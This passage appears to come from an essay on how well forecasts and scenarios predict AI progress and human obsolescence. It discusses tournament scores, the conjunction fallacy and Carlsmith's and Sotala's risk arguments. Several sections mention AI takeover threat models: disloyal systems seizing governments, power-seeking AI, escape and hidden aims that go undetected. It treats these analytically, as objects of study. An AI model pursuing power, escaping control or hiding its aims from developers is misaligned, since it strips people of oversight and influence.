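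A forecaster's good record can be misleading. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11 per cent and the other participants 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had. Human obsolescence has not happened, so until it does, the forecasters who give it the lowest probability will have the best scores.

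### Early enthusiasts were decades too soon

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had already predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took about forty. (Simon did not expect people to become idle. He thought comparative advantage would keep them in work.)

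Simon's mistake was common. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made. The experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

A date twenty years away is close enough to interest people and far enough off that nobody will check the forecast soon. Forecasters who keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years will eventually be right, if it ever arrives. The failures of the 1960s therefore show that such predictions are worthless as evidence, but not that AI is still far off. Simon also had only a few early programs to go on, while forecasters today can at least plot a trend, although they disagree about how to extend it.

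### Recent forecasters were often too late

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided many of the faults on Muehlhauser's list, because its questions were precise and everyone gave probabilities. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* One question was when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

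| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

An event with a 2.3 per cent chance will sometimes happen, but four such surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse. The four mistakes were related, though, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

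The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

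Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, and that such rules do well on these questions. For human obsolescence, the no-change rule would be dangerous, because it always fails to predict the first time a machine does something new.

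Epoch AI found that people forecasting just one year ahead, for 2025, made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI progress. They expected AI to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but it reached 81. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. They may have overcorrected on the tests after earlier surprises, but one year of results isn't enough to tell.

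### Scoring a scenario

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI in a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". He anticipated the rise of chatbots and of models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

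This is an impressive record for a post written more than a year before ChatGPT, but it is hard to quantify. There were no rival predictions to compare it with, and Alexander was about to publish a scenario with the post's author. People also remember the post because it did well, and nobody has counted the other scenarios from 2021 that did badly.

*AI 2027* is easier to score because it contains many numerical predictions. The forecasters assessed their own work in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compares real progress with the story's and concludes that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the story places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in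 the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario in August and put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Some individual results from the two gradings are below.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5 per cent |
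| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI transforms coding in early 2026 | The authors count this as a clear success |
| China's government combines its companies' AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors have seen no sign of it |
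| The public becomes much more concerned with AI | The survey they had chosen showed no rise |

The increase from 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 doesn't mean that AI sped up by that much. For the second grading, the authors dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, where they had done badly. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February they averaged within categories first, explaining that they didn't want computing power to dominate the result. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would also have been reasonable, and would have given 75 per cent instead of about 65, because seven of them concerned computing power and most of those were on schedule.

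They also had to grade predictions about things that nobody has measured well. One of their lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, they explained that the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* appeared, an experiment by METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought AI was speeding up research about as much as they had originally believed it was at the beginning.

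Authors may unintentionally grade their own work too generously, so the reactions of people who disagreed with them are useful. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the timelines model before publication and expected slower progress. They found the story far-fetched at the time, but a year later they wrote that many of its details seemed "scarily close" to reality.

A score for pace also depends on the assumption that events are following the scenario's path. Events could move at 65 per cent of the predicted pace and still lead to a different outcome. Most of what made *AI 2027* alarming, including the disloyal systems that come to control governments, happens after the period that the gradings cover.

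### From test scores to society

The recent successful forecasts were mostly about what AI would be able to do one to five years later. Human obsolescence is a social outcome, probably decades away, and there are several reasons to doubt that skill at forecasting AI capabilities carries over to forecasting it.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The scores so far therefore give no basis for choosing between the specialists' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction this century.

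Social effects also seem harder to predict than technology. George Wise's 1976 paper *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* compared technological predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Kokotajlo's predictions about propaganda, public concern and the Chinese government's plans, which all depend on how people respond to AI, also did worse than his predictions about the technology. The pattern isn't perfect, because a company's revenue depends on people too, and *AI 2027* underestimated it only slightly.

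Even a perfect record of forecasting AI capabilities would not settle the main disagreement, which is about how those capabilities will affect people. Imagine two forecasters who both see a 70 per cent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2030. If it can, the first expects an 80 per cent chance that people will have lost most of their influence by 2060, and the second expects 5 per cent. If it can't, both expect people to keep their influence. Their overall forecasts of that loss are therefore 56 per cent and 3.5 per cent. If AI does reach that level by 2030, both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.09, where 0 is perfect, and their forecasts for 2060 become 80 and 5 per cent. They now disagree more than before, and because their scores are the same, we can't use them to judge who is more likely to be right about 2060.

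Failed forecasts can be more informative. If AI still couldn't do most office work in 2045, anyone who had predicted that AI would cause mass unemployment by 2040 would have been wrong, whatever they believed about society.

Forecasts of lost influence can't be scored until someone makes them precise. Notes published by Open Philanthropy describe one way to do this, which is to name judges in advance and ask forecasters to predict what they will decide. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a disputed energy technology, with two judges and a panel of three physicists in reserve in case they disagreed. This would be harder for a question about 2060, because the judges might have died or come to see their own loss of influence as normal.

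Forecasts about humans losing their economic role are easier to check. One tournament question, due to be answered in 2030, is what share of people in rich countries will be working or looking for work.

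## Does a detailed story make a future seem too likely?

A forecast about employment in 2030 contains one claim. A story like *AI 2027* contains hundreds, and all of them have to come true for events to unfold exactly as written. The conjunction rule of probability theory covers such cases. It holds that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

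The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will take over a government by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance that, if they do, they will start with the tax office. The chance of a takeover that starts with the tax office is then 5 per cent. Adding details can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. But the more detailed story may well feel more likely, because the reader can picture how it would happen.

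### The invasion of Poland

In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters make this mistake. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations.

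The geometric mean of the answers, which limits the influence of a few high ones, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. The forecasters who read the longer story rated it more than three times as likely as the others rated the suspension alone, even though the suspension happens in every future where both events happen.

A detail seems to make a story more believable largely by supplying a plausible cause. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second statement. When the age belonged to a different man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, the share fell to 29 per cent. The researchers suggest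 that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the whole story.

Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to read "suspension" as a suspension without an invasion. It is harder to rule out that the second group learned something from its statement. If an invasion of Poland was the most likely cause of a suspension and few people in the first group thought of it, their estimate of 0.14 per cent may have been too low. A story can correct an underestimate as well as create an overestimate, and the size of the difference between the two estimates doesn't show which happened.

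In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the economist Jason Collins recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Among a hundred men, it is fairly obvious that those over 55 who have had heart attacks can't outnumber all those who have had heart attacks. Readers of scenarios can do the same by imagining a thousand possible futures and asking how many contain the story's ending, and then how many of those reach it the way the story does.

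Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. Each step towards success looks likely, but a plan can fail in many ways that look unlikely when considered one at a time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the disloyal systems' plan works. A suspicious auditor, a badly timed power cut or an engineer with a grudge might have stopped it, but few readers will add up the chances of events that this ending leaves out.

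### Imagining a future and splitting it up

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a causal explanation. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Students who also had to explain the imagined result did not differ from those who only imagined it.

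In his second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. The effect is therefore real but inconsistent, and both experiments concerned events that students already knew a lot about.

Philip Tetlock reported a larger effect among experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them whether Canada would break up, at a time when Quebec was considering independence. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when experts first answered the plain question, their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the outcomes into many smaller scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of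 bitterness. The probabilities for these scenarios added up to 1.58 on average.

This can happen even when each answer looks reasonable on its own. An expert might give Canada a 30 per cent chance of breaking up and a 70 per cent chance of staying whole. She then considers six ways it might break up and gives each 10 per cent, because none of them is absurd. The break-up scenarios now total 60 per cent, which brings her overall total to 130 per cent. If she scales everything down to add up to 100, the chance of a break-up becomes 46 per cent, about half as much again as her first estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

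The experts Tetlock called foxes were the worst affected. Foxes draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09, and when they adjusted them to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Econlib (2006) adds that the exercise raised estimates for events that did not happen, and that the foxes who made the largest errors were specialists in the subject. Open-minded readers who know a lot about AI may therefore have the most reason to worry about reading one vivid scenario after another.

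### Chains of steps and alternative routes

If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that they all happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 35 per cent. Someone who finds every step believable can easily miss how small the combined chance is.

The opposite error is to forget that an outcome can come about in several ways. Suppose five independent routes lead to the same outcome, and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is $0.9^5$, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 per cent.

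Real steps and routes are rarely independent, and this can change the answers enormously.

| | Independent | All happen together or not at all | As opposed to one another as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 80 per cent each: chance that all happen | 11% | 80% | 0% |
| Ten steps at 90 per cent each: chance that all happen | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Five routes at 10 per cent each: chance of at least one | 41% | 10% | 50% |

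When steps share a common cause, the whole chain is more likely, because if the first step happens, the others probably will too. But when routes share a common cause, it is less likely that at least one of them succeeds. If all five routes depend on the same discovery and always succeed once somebody makes it, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10 per cent, the same as for a single route.

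### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of arithmetic to a takeover by AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power would help those plans. He broke the danger into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. In 2023 superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment did the same, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

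| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
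| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the rest. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then contain the damage. Their estimate for the sixth premise is partly a value judgement about a world run by AI systems, so forecasting skill may not help much with it.

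Carlsmith cautions against relying on his 5 per cent estimate. Using low and high guesses for each premise, he got totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

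### Do long chains make the danger look too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls one misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and $0.5^6$ is just under 2 per cent. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, explains that a candidate who has already passed five stages is plainly stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chance of passing the sixth should be well above 50 per cent.

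Yudkowsky also points out that forecasters often treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it, and that people dislike giving extreme probabilities. If five stages are each 99 per cent likely but a cautious reader gives each one 80 per cent, the reader will put the chance of all five happening at 33 per cent instead of 95. A sceptic who wants a low estimate can get one by listing more stages.

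He also accused the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the fallacy, for estimating the chance that a person frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted the answer to be high. He concedes that it is hard to imagine a series of surprises and change one's mind as much as one would after living through them. But he defends the method because businesses use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. Those businesses can check their estimates against thousands of customers, though, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

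Carlsmith anticipated the objection that splitting the risk into many premises makes the total too low. He recalculated it with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He says this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six. The superforecasters' estimates are a better check. When they estimated the total, their median was 1 per cent, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Some of the gap may be a statistical effect, since a group's median for the total need not equal the product of its medians for the premises, but it is also what one would expect if splitting the risk into premises lowered the estimate.

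Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Carlsmith's 5 per cent was "much too low" and put the risk above 77 per cent. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) is one of several reviews that Carlsmith received. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers multiplied to 0.00002 per cent. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, which requires six conditions to hold together, with the view of Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions would be enough for disaster.

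The estimated risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on which outcome is written as a chain of steps. Suppose a cautious reader gives a 60 per cent chance to each of five steps that lead to a takeover. The risk comes out at about 8 per cent. Now suppose she reads a list of five things that must all go right for people to keep control, such as developers finding a way to make AI systems loyal and every company using it. If she gives each an 80 per cent chance, the chance of keeping control is about 33 per cent. That puts the risk at about 67 per cent, which contradicts her first estimate even though all her answers looked moderate.

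### Sotala's alternative routes

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes. An AI system could escape, or its owner could give it more freedom to keep up with competitors. It could become powerful by improving itself quickly, or by slowly taking over work that people depend on. One system could do this alone, or many could do it together. A system might also cause a catastrophe without having enough power to overrule everybody. Showing that one of these stories is far-fetched therefore does little to show that people are safe.

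This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger by finding flaws in *AI 2027*. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that the method has the opposite bias. People find moderate probabilities reasonable here too, so an author can make almost anything look likely by adding more routes and slightly overestimating the chance of each. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they divided Canada's future into separate scenarios.

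Sotala's routes also share causes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that developers build powerful systems with harmful aims and fail to notice. If they do, each of five routes has an independent 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Each route then has a 10 per cent chance overall, as in the table, but the total risk is about 19 per cent, not 41:

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.5^5) \approx 0.19$$

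In this example, disaster is 97 per cent likely once the harmful systems exist, and blocking a single route would barely reduce that. The overall risk therefore depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent chance that somebody builds such systems. Having five routes to disaster makes a dangerous system much harder to stop, but doesn't raise that chance.

### Does scenario planning reduce bias?

Planners usually recommend scenarios as a cure for bias, and some experiments support this. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that people who completed a full scenario-planning process were less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They also made better decisions than people who used ordinary planning tools.

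Later evidence comes from a large forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run. Some participants were trained to develop scenarios and others to reason about probabilities, each for less than an hour a year. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this training a rare exception to the finding that teaching people about their biases does little to improve their decisions. Forecasters in the scenario training were taught to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. That last instruction addressed the error Tetlock had found earlier, which may be why the scenario training helped.

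Even so, Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing earlier work in the introduction to their paper on Polyscene, describe the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed. One difficulty is that there are different biases to measure. Someone who has worked through four futures may be less likely to be swayed by a clever description of one option, yet still give the four futures probabilities that add up to 150 per cent. That error matters less to a company that wants to be ready for a surprise than to a reader who wants to know how likely human obsolescence is.

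### Novels and plays as evidence

Fiction writers described some of these futures long before researchers did. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate rooms while a machine supplies their food, air and conversation. Over generations they lose the ability to understand or repair it. They complain as it gets worse, then get used to each new fault, until it fails and they die. Nobody in the story seizes power. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", robots do all the work and people stop having children before the robots revolt.

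Neither author had a model, and at the time nobody could have built a useful one. Fiction can explore how people might feel and behave in situations that economists leave out because they can't put them into equations. A careful story can also refute the claim that no sequence of believable human choices could lead to some outcome.

The number of stories about robot uprisings reflects what audiences enjoy more than how likely an uprising is. Writers need conflict, characters who matter and an ending. Few people would buy tickets to a film in which a safety team finds a fault during testing and fixes it. A slow loss of human influence is also hard to dramatise, since it has no villain and may take longer than any character lives. Drama therefore makes takeovers too prominent, compared both with futures that go well and with less dramatic failures. Forecasters who want people to read their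 scenarios face the same pressure, even if they don't regard themselves as writing fiction.

### Reading a scenario without overrating it

Readers can reduce a story's influence on their estimates by reading a second story with a different ending. Anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes all the later ones, is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020). The second story should be as detailed as the first, because a vivid disaster will easily seem more likely than a good outcome described in one dull paragraph. Since extra scenarios can also inflate the total probability, the reader should then make her probabilities add up to 100 per cent, including a share for futures that nobody has written.

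It also helps to write down a probability before reading a scenario. Suppose someone gives a 15 per cent chance that AI systems will control a major government by 2040, then reads a gripping scenario and feels that 30 per cent is about right. She can ask which part of the story changed her mind. Some increase makes sense if the story described a mechanism she had never considered, but she should probably go back to 15 per cent if she can only say that the ending now seems more real.

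Finally, she can give separate probabilities to the core claim and the detailed version. Suppose she gives 20 per cent to AI control of a major government, and 1 per cent to the story's version, in which the systems gain control through a peace treaty. If a critic proves that the treaty could never happen, her 20 per cent should fall only to about 19. She would have a much better reason to change her mind if a critic showed that developers can reliably detect hidden aims, because most of the other ways for AI systems to take control depend on developers missing those aims.

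## What can a scenario show when no probability can be given?

David Thorstad and Nate Soares both assessed Joseph Carlsmith's argument about an AI takeover, and their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of almost four million. Analysts face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or the right model. A reader then gains little by asking how likely a scenario is, but can still ask whether it could happen at all. Detail helps answer that question, because an author who fills in every step has to show how each one could lead to the next. But showing that a scenario is possible rarely gives anyone a reason to act, because so many other things are possible too.

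### From "if" to "then"

Philosophers debated this question about nanotechnology well before AI became the main example. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complained that ethicists were debating immortality and mind-reading machines as though these were already on the way. Their arguments typically started with a conditional about a distant technology and ended with a demand on people alive today. For example, if doctors could ever stop ageing, society would have to ask whether refusing someone the treatment was a kind of murder. That is a fair question, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research now is an accomplice to murder. That claim no longer includes the "if", although nobody has come any closer to stopping ageing.

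Arguments about obsolescence can go wrong in the same way. If machines did all the work, people would need some other income, but it doesn't follow that governments must replace wages now. To support that conclusion, a writer has to say when the machines might arrive and how long it would take to set up a replacement for wages.

Nordmann also thinks ethical concern is scarce, so concern for remote futures leaves less for the present. While ethicists worried about machines that might one day read thoughts, doctors were already using brain electrodes to control patients' tremors and change their moods. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthrough.

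One of Nordmann's targets was Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that failing to prove something impossible isn't enough reason to take it seriously. He was right, since the same reasoning would justify taking a visit from aliens seriously. But human-level AI by 2050 now has more support than a lack of disproof. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' combined forecast for machines that can do every task was 2042.

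Another of his examples has fared better than he expected. He criticised workshop minutes about devices that let paralysed people spell out words. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the minutes extrapolated this to the speed of natural speech by 2020. The date was too early, but in 2023 a team in San Francisco reported that a paralysed woman's brain implant could produce 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech. (The implant decodes attempts to speak, so Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts still stand.)

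Some AI scenarios now meet Nordmann's own standard for what deserves attention. He says people can recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether the vision behind it already attracts research money. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and note that OpenAI's founding charter uses a similar definition. Companies are raising enormous sums to build such systems, so the scenario in which humans lose their economic role passes Nordmann's test, though it is much harder to say the same of the one in which people move their minds into machines.

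In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that speculation isn't the real problem, and that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, science would advance without ethical guidance. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, and an unlikely outcome can matter a great deal if it is bad enough. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already works this way, since a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of 10.

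Her reply works well when someone can supply the 1 per cent, but when estimates differ as much as Thorstad's and Soares's, almost any amount of attention can look justified.

Others have tried to limit the uses of speculation. The philosopher Armin Grunwald accepts it if authors are clear about what kind of knowledge they claim, but he won't call the result applied ethics. A stricter opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that idealised technologies can teach us something theoretical but can't support practical recommendations. By that standard, Danaher and Bostrom could still ask what people would live for without work, but the AI Futures Project couldn't recommend its Plan A. That seems too strict, because a government may have to decide on a treaty or a tax before anyone knows the details of the technology.

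### What someone has shown to be possible

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz offers a way to say more than "it could happen". He separates possibilities that have been verified from those that have been falsified. For Betz, verifying a possibility means showing that it is consistent with what people already know, whether or not it comes true. Falsifying one means showing that it is false, given what people know. Many hypotheses have been stated but not yet verified or falsified.

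Claims about obsolescence fall into all three groups. Saudi Arabia's population lives comfortably with little say over its government, so no model is needed to show that this is possible. Robots can't go on doubling in number every month, because the descendants of a single one-kilogram robot would outweigh the Earth within seven years. A central claim of gradual disempowerment is that a state that needs almost nobody's work will stop serving its people. This is so far only a hypothesis, as is the more hopeful claim that such a state would go on serving them. Neither claim has a precedent, so both sides bear some of the burden of proof.

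A planner who considers only verified possibilities will miss anything really new. In 1930 nobody could have shown that an atomic bomb would work, because physicists hadn't yet discovered the neutron. But considering every possibility that nobody has ruled out would be an endless task, since even AI systems losing interest in people and leaving for Jupiter would count. Betz presents his finer distinctions as a way out of this dilemma. He argues that every kind of possibility is relevant to decisions, so policymakers don't have to pick one, but they do need to know which kind they are looking at.

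A hypothesis can also move from one group to another. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, recall that nanotechnology is often traced to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who pointed out that the principles of physics don't forbid moving things atom by atom. At the time, this showed only that physics didn't rule it out. Thirty years later, researchers at IBM showed that it could be done by spelling out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

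Models and stories can help show that an outcome is possible, though less than they seem to. Korinek and Suh's simulations show that a wage collapse is consistent with their equations. Showing that it is consistent with everything economists know would also require showing that the equations omit nothing that would prevent it. Betz makes a similar point about climate models. A scenario like *AI 2027* has the same limitation, because a story without contradictions may still ignore a fact that makes its ending impossible.

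*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, another paper by Betz (2016), warns against putting numbers on uncertainties that don't support them and against underestimating how much could happen. Five well-written scenarios, for example, can easily give the impression that no other futures are possible.

Some philosophers think analysts should estimate how likely outcomes are, not just which ones are possible. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* points out that climate scientists regularly combine models to produce probabilities. But climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, while forecasters of human obsolescence have no records of economies that stopped needing people.

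### Two tests for "it could happen"

In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns that far-fetched scenarios are hard to justify in applied ethics and can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent problems. But he accepts some arguments from a bare possibility. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol and, as a joke, is about to point it at his own head and pull the trigger. If a friend points out that it might be loaded, the visitor should put it down, even though he has no reason to think it is loaded, because he loses nothing by stopping.

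Few decisions are that simple, because almost any action could lead to almost anything. Opening a bakery could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could deciding not to open it. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same cause could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether the harm is just as plausible if people do the opposite.

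Consider the claim that governments shouldn't let AI systems make routine decisions, because people could lose their influence over the state.

- **Alternative effects.** The same policy could give people more influence. A system that decides planning applications could explain every refusal in plain language and hear an appeal the same day, where an applicant now waits months for a letter.
- **Alternative causes.** People could also lose influence if governments refuse to use AI. Officials who have to read thousands of pages that a developer's AI wrote overnight may end up approving whatever the developer wants.

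The claim fails both tests as it stands. That doesn't mean governments should hand over their decisions to AI, because, as Hansson notes, an equally weighty opposite possibility only cancels the argument. A narrower claim does better, namely that a government that dismisses everyone who knows how to make a decision may be unable to take that decision back from AI. It is hard to see how this could increase people's influence. A government can avoid this danger by keeping its staff in practice, which is a less drastic remedy than banning AI from public offices.

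The tests protect people from considering only the possibilities that somebody happened to mention or that suit their own side. But Hansson counts two effects as equally plausible if nobody can tell which is more plausible, so the less people know, the more easily they can cancel any warning. Betz calls such arguments weak and preliminary because better information will replace them.

Hansson's later procedure, in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011), partly deals with this by putting a scientific evaluation before the two tests. After the tests, he asks how serious the remaining possibilities are. He treats possibilities as more serious if they are new, have no limits in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. Permanent loss of influence over the whole world would meet all these criteria, but a one-year slump in jobs for junior programmers would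 not. Finally, he looks for a course of action that people could defend afterwards, whatever happens.

### Fear and exaggeration

Some philosophers defend dark scenarios without claiming that they are likely, as Hans Jonas did in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He observed that technology now affects people far in the future, but our ability to predict its effects hasn't kept up. He also thought that we recognise evils more easily than goods. For example, most people think little about their health until they fall ill. He therefore recommended a "heuristics of fear", which means imagining what we could lose in order to find out what we value. Harm to people who don't exist yet doesn't automatically frighten us, so Jonas considered it a duty to picture such harm and let it move us.

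Readers of Forster's *The Machine Stops* may find its characters' life horrible even before the machine breaks down. If so, they learn that they want more than comfort, though they learn nothing about how likely such a life is.

Günther Anders used exaggeration for a different purpose, because he was writing about the present. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) he describes "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being less perfect than the things they have made. He tells of a companion at an exhibition of machinery who hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were compared with the machines. Anders admitted that he exaggerated, and compared his method to a microscope, which enlarges things that nobody could otherwise see.

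The comparison is good, but it also shows a limit of exaggeration. A microscope can reveal bacteria in a drop of water, but the size of the image doesn't indicate how dangerous they are. Readers also need to be able to recognize the exaggerated thing in real life. With Anders they often can, for example in an illustrator who stops drawing because software produces a similar picture in seconds.

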